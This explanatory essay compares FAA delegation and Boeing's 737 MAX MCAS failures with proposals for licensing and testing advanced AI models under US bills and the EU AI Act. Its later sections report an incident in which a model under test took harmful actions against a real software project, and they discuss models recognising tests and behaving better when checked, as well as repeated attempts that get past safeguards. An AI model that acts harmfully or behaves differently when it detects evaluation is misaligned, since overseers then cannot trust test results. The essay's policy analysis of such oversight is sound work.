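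### Why manufacturers' employees check their own aircraft

Congress first allowed delegation in 1950, before Boeing applied to certify the 707. An airliner needs thousands of separate findings, most of them routine, and the engineers who designed a hydraulic pump know it better than any official. In March 2019, Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate subcommittee that doing all this work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

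For most of its history the FAA appointed individual engineers, who reported to its own specialists. In 2009 it gave Boeing an "organization designation authorization", under which the company chose and managed the engineers and answered to the FAA for the whole unit. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit's members, who numbered about 1,500.

Delegation works if the regulator itself reviews the new and dangerous parts of a design. The company also has to tell the regulator about later changes, because the regulator decides which parts to review from the company's initial description of the design. The company's engineers have to be able to report bad news without harming their careers.

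### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter when the rules required it to feel heavier. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tailplane to push the nose down. Boeing originally designed it for fast, tight turns that airline pilots almost never make. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to slow flight, where test pilots had found similar handling problems.

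| | Early design | From March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | steep angle of attack and high g-force | steep angle of attack alone |
| Largest tailplane movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The aircraft had two vanes that measured angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. In the early design, a faulty vane could not trigger MCAS in level flight, because MCAS also needed a high g-force to activate. The 2016 change removed the g-force requirement and made each movement four times as large. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again.

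Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which may occur once in 100,000 hours. It assumed that pilots would counter the movement within about four seconds. As an invented example, if a vane wrongly reads high once in 200,000 hours, one vane meets the limit for a major condition, but a fleet of 350 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would have about five such events a year. If Boeing had rated the condition catastrophic, it could not have let any single failure cause it. Comparing the two vanes would have made an unwanted activation far less likely, because two independent vanes would fail in the same hour only once in 40 billion hours.

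The decision to rely on one vane depended on an assumption about pilots, and Boeing had evidence against it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tailplane's movement but not the stall warning and conflicting speed readings that a failed vane also causes. Pilots in the tests therefore had an easier problem than pilots in service would.

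### What the FAA did not know

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. In the same month as the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

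The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Its details were scattered across documents about other systems. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had understood it.

Boeing's delegated engineers had all the access an inspector could want, but they worked for managers who had a schedule to meet. In December 2015 one of these engineers asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty vane. According to the House committee, four of them knew about the ten-second response and none reported it to the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of those who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

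On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A replacement angle-of-attack vane was reading 21 degrees too high, which caused the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the tailplane's motor. In December its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

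Delegation made it easy for an important change to go unexamined, because the people who understood the change best answered to Boeing. But delegation was not the only cause of the 346 deaths. Indonesian investigators also faulted maintenance at Lion Air, and the NTSB thought Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. More FAA engineers might not have helped, since the FAA already employed people who knew about the change and did not pass the information on.

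### The 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but tried to repair it with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about a design, with penalties for concealing it. It also penalises managers who interfere with delegated engineers, and requires the FAA to approve each engineer in a unit such as Boeing's. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

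The FAA is still putting parts of the law into effect. An April 2024 rule gives existing aircraft manufacturers until May 2027 to set up safety management systems. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation less likely but still possible. Even so, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years in 2025, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX.

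Foreign regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA's findings. EASA did its own review of the 737 MAX and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Britain had similarly insisted on its own tests of the 707.

### Proposals to approve AI models

OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful AI models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but governments later turned to asking developers to publish their own safety frameworks. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed going further. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and calls for regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA. Outside testers would assess every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds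 up the other three. The government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable.

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

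| Proposal | Who checks the models | What the government could do | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | independent verification organisations | refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Senate bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | independent verification organisations | block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | House bill, not law |
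| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside companies | set standards, block releases, limit how fast capabilities grow | discussion draft |
| Amodei's November plan | outside testers and embedded evaluators | block risky training | outline in an essay |
| White House accord | auditors that companies hire | rely on the companies' promises | voluntary |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to type certification because a developer would need approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

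The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original as scaling developers' duties to their size and setting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revision lets states go further, and the Republican who led the original has not formally joined it.

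The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of these proposals. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The earlier test matters because a developer can give a model to thousands of its own staff long before customers see it. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors include one Republican. According to a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

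None of the bills is likely to pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that no AI bill from those committees had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to improve the chances of legislation, though the White House may resist it.

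*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) went beyond the June proposal and outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to pace development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

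The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. In an accord signed on 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that the companies must hire the auditors by 31 December and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check against. For the 707, by contrast, the regulator set the certification basis before it judged the evidence.

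### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI mainly by use. A system is "high-risk" if it is meant for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, let people oversee the system, and monitor it after sale.

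| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The two later dates come from an amendment that the European Parliament and national governments agreed on in May 2026. Aircraft and cars mostly stay under their own approval rules.

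For most uses on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies, without an outside check. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have extra duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission about such a model but does not need approval to release it.

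### Who pays the checker

Amodei's June essay offers a choice between evaluation by a government agency "similar to the FAA" and evaluation by private organisations that the government authorises. In practice, Boeing employees do much of the FAA's evaluation, so the FAA is a poor example of a government body doing its own testing. The 737 MAX is also useful evidence about embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access, as Boeing's delegated engineers had. The important question is therefore whether the AI company can also affect the evaluators' pay and careers.

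In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, and an evaluator with only about five possible large customers would know that.

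Supporters of private evaluation think competition can instead make evaluators more careful. Andrew Freedman, who heads the group Fathom, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". That could work for common, visible failures, because an evaluator that missed many of them would lose its reputation, but it would work badly for rare disasters. If an unsafe model had a 1 percent chance of causing one each year, an evaluator that approved every unsafe model it saw could stay in business for decades. A regulator could make evaluators less dependent on the developers they evaluate by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee that all developers share.

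### A model has no fixed use

The 707's certificate covered a defined job, and Boeing could test the aircraft near the stated limits. But the same general-purpose model might do tasks as different as drafting a wedding speech and writing software for a water company.

Some researchers think this defeats the comparison. Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that engineers cannot properly assess a system's safety without an operational design domain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. A model asked to write a polite email with an attachment has no access to the attachment, which could be an invoice or a virus, so no test of the model alone could reveal the danger.

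Amodei's four dangers are a partial answer, because a regulator would only have to find that a model does not greatly help with a few terrible uses, rather than that it is safe for every use. Evaluators can test whether a model finds serious flaws in software or gives useful advice on growing a pathogen. Such a finding would cover much less than a type certificate does, since a hospital could not use it to decide whether to trust the model with patients.

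Even this narrower test has a difficulty that aircraft testing lacks. Gusts do not search for the weakest rivet, but people search for requests that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of harmful requests. Someone who tries 1,000 variations, each with an independent chance of success, will get through with a probability of:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent

Safeguards with an excellent average success rate can therefore still give little protection against a determined attacker. Evaluators have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would, and a developer can ban accounts that repeatedly try to get past the safeguards. Neither helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can then run the model on their own computers and remove the safeguards.

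### A model may recognise a test

Unlike an airframe, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, investigated an incident in which an Anthropic model under test took harmful actions against a real software project, though no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that newer Anthropic models misbehaved less when it replayed the scenario, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested.

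The improvement is therefore hard to interpret, because the newer models may be better behaved in general or only when they detect signs of being checked. A model might also behave worse in a test because it assumes that no real person can be hurt. The institute's results are evidence against that explanation for the original model, which did not attack less often when told that the target was a real person.

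Tests can provide much less evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 3,000 independent tests without an unsafe action normally support a claim that the rate of unsafe actions is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90 percent of them as tests, only 300 show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, and they support a claim of less than 1 in 100. Evaluators can count only the cases where the model mentions being tested, and it may recognise other tests without saying so.

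Regulators have dealt before with machines that could detect a test. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and clean their exhaust more thoroughly while being tested. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and from 2017 the EU added road tests to its approval of new car types.

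The same remedy can help with AI. Evaluators can build tests from records of real work, and developers can monitor what models do after release. But a model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and investigators can't locate this in a line of code, as they could with the deception Volkswagen's engineers wrote into their software. Tests before release are therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft, and approval must rely more on service records.

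### Objections to an FAA for AI

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. It suggests that, with so few, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. If testing took 100 specialists at $500,000 each, it would cost $50 million a year, a small fraction of the FAA's $1.8 billion estimate for ending delegation. A computing threshold could keep small companies exempt. The cost would rise if regulators also had to approve thousands of products built on the models.

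Delay is a more serious problem. Boeing waited three years for the 707's certificate, while AI companies release new models every few months. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. A slow review would also keep useful models from doctors, programmers and people defending computer networks. Reviews would have to finish within weeks, which is feasible if evaluators start work during training and the regulator has enough staff.

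The institute points out that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. Suppose five companies each release six models a year, and one team needs eight weeks to assess a model. Five teams can assess 32 models a year, just enough for the 30 released. Four teams can assess only 26, so the backlog grows by four every year. The agency would then have to delay releases or check less thoroughly, and companies would press for the second option.

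The regulator may also lack expertise, since AI companies can pay far more than governments. The UK institute's investigation suggests that a government body can do serious technical work on the most advanced models, at least with the developer's cooperation. But expertise may not be enough, because the FAA had capable engineers for the 737 MAX who never received the right documents. A new agency would therefore need a legal right to information about every significant change to a model, including changes made after testing.

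Critics also fear capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it proposed to slow. Anthropic's draft bill gave this objection some force, because it would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through one of a few listed causes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this restriction might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

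The draft also put the burden of proof on the government, which would have had to show that a model was dangerous, whereas Boeing had to show that the 707 was safe. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and during that time an official who had to prove imminent danger would have had little evidence.

Amodei's November plan is harder to dismiss as self-serving. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval his arguments that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that following the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep companies from choosing their own evaluators or setting the threshold for blocking a model. It is a weaker reason to have no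 regulator, since companies would then set all the rules.

### Approving the application instead

Regulators could avoid part of the problem by approving each product built on a model. A tool that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first has a defined use, and its developer can measure its mistakes by comparing its decisions with doctors'. The EU's AI Act works largely this way. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for such a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, even if someone else trained the model.

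Approving applications of AI one at a time is suited to catching errors in a known job, but it does little about the dangers on Amodei's list. Someone planning a cyberattack will not apply for approval. A model can also cause harm inside the company that built it, before any application exists. And if 1,000 approved products were built on one model, they would share its faults, although each assessor would have seen only one product.

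Aviation regulators handle a similar problem in two steps. They give an engine its own type certificate, and the aircraft's manufacturer then has to show that the engine works safely in that particular aircraft. A regulator could likewise test a model for a few severe dangers and leave whoever approves a medical product to assess how the model performs in a hospital. The two steps would be harder to separate than they are for engines, because an engine's maker can state thrust and temperature limits that the aircraft's designer can rely on, but nobody can yet write a comparable data sheet for how a model will behave in a new task.

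The developer would also need to control which version of the model the product uses. Many products send requests over the internet to a model that its supplier can update at any time. If the supplier replaced the model behind the emergency tool, doctors would be using a tool that nobody had assessed.
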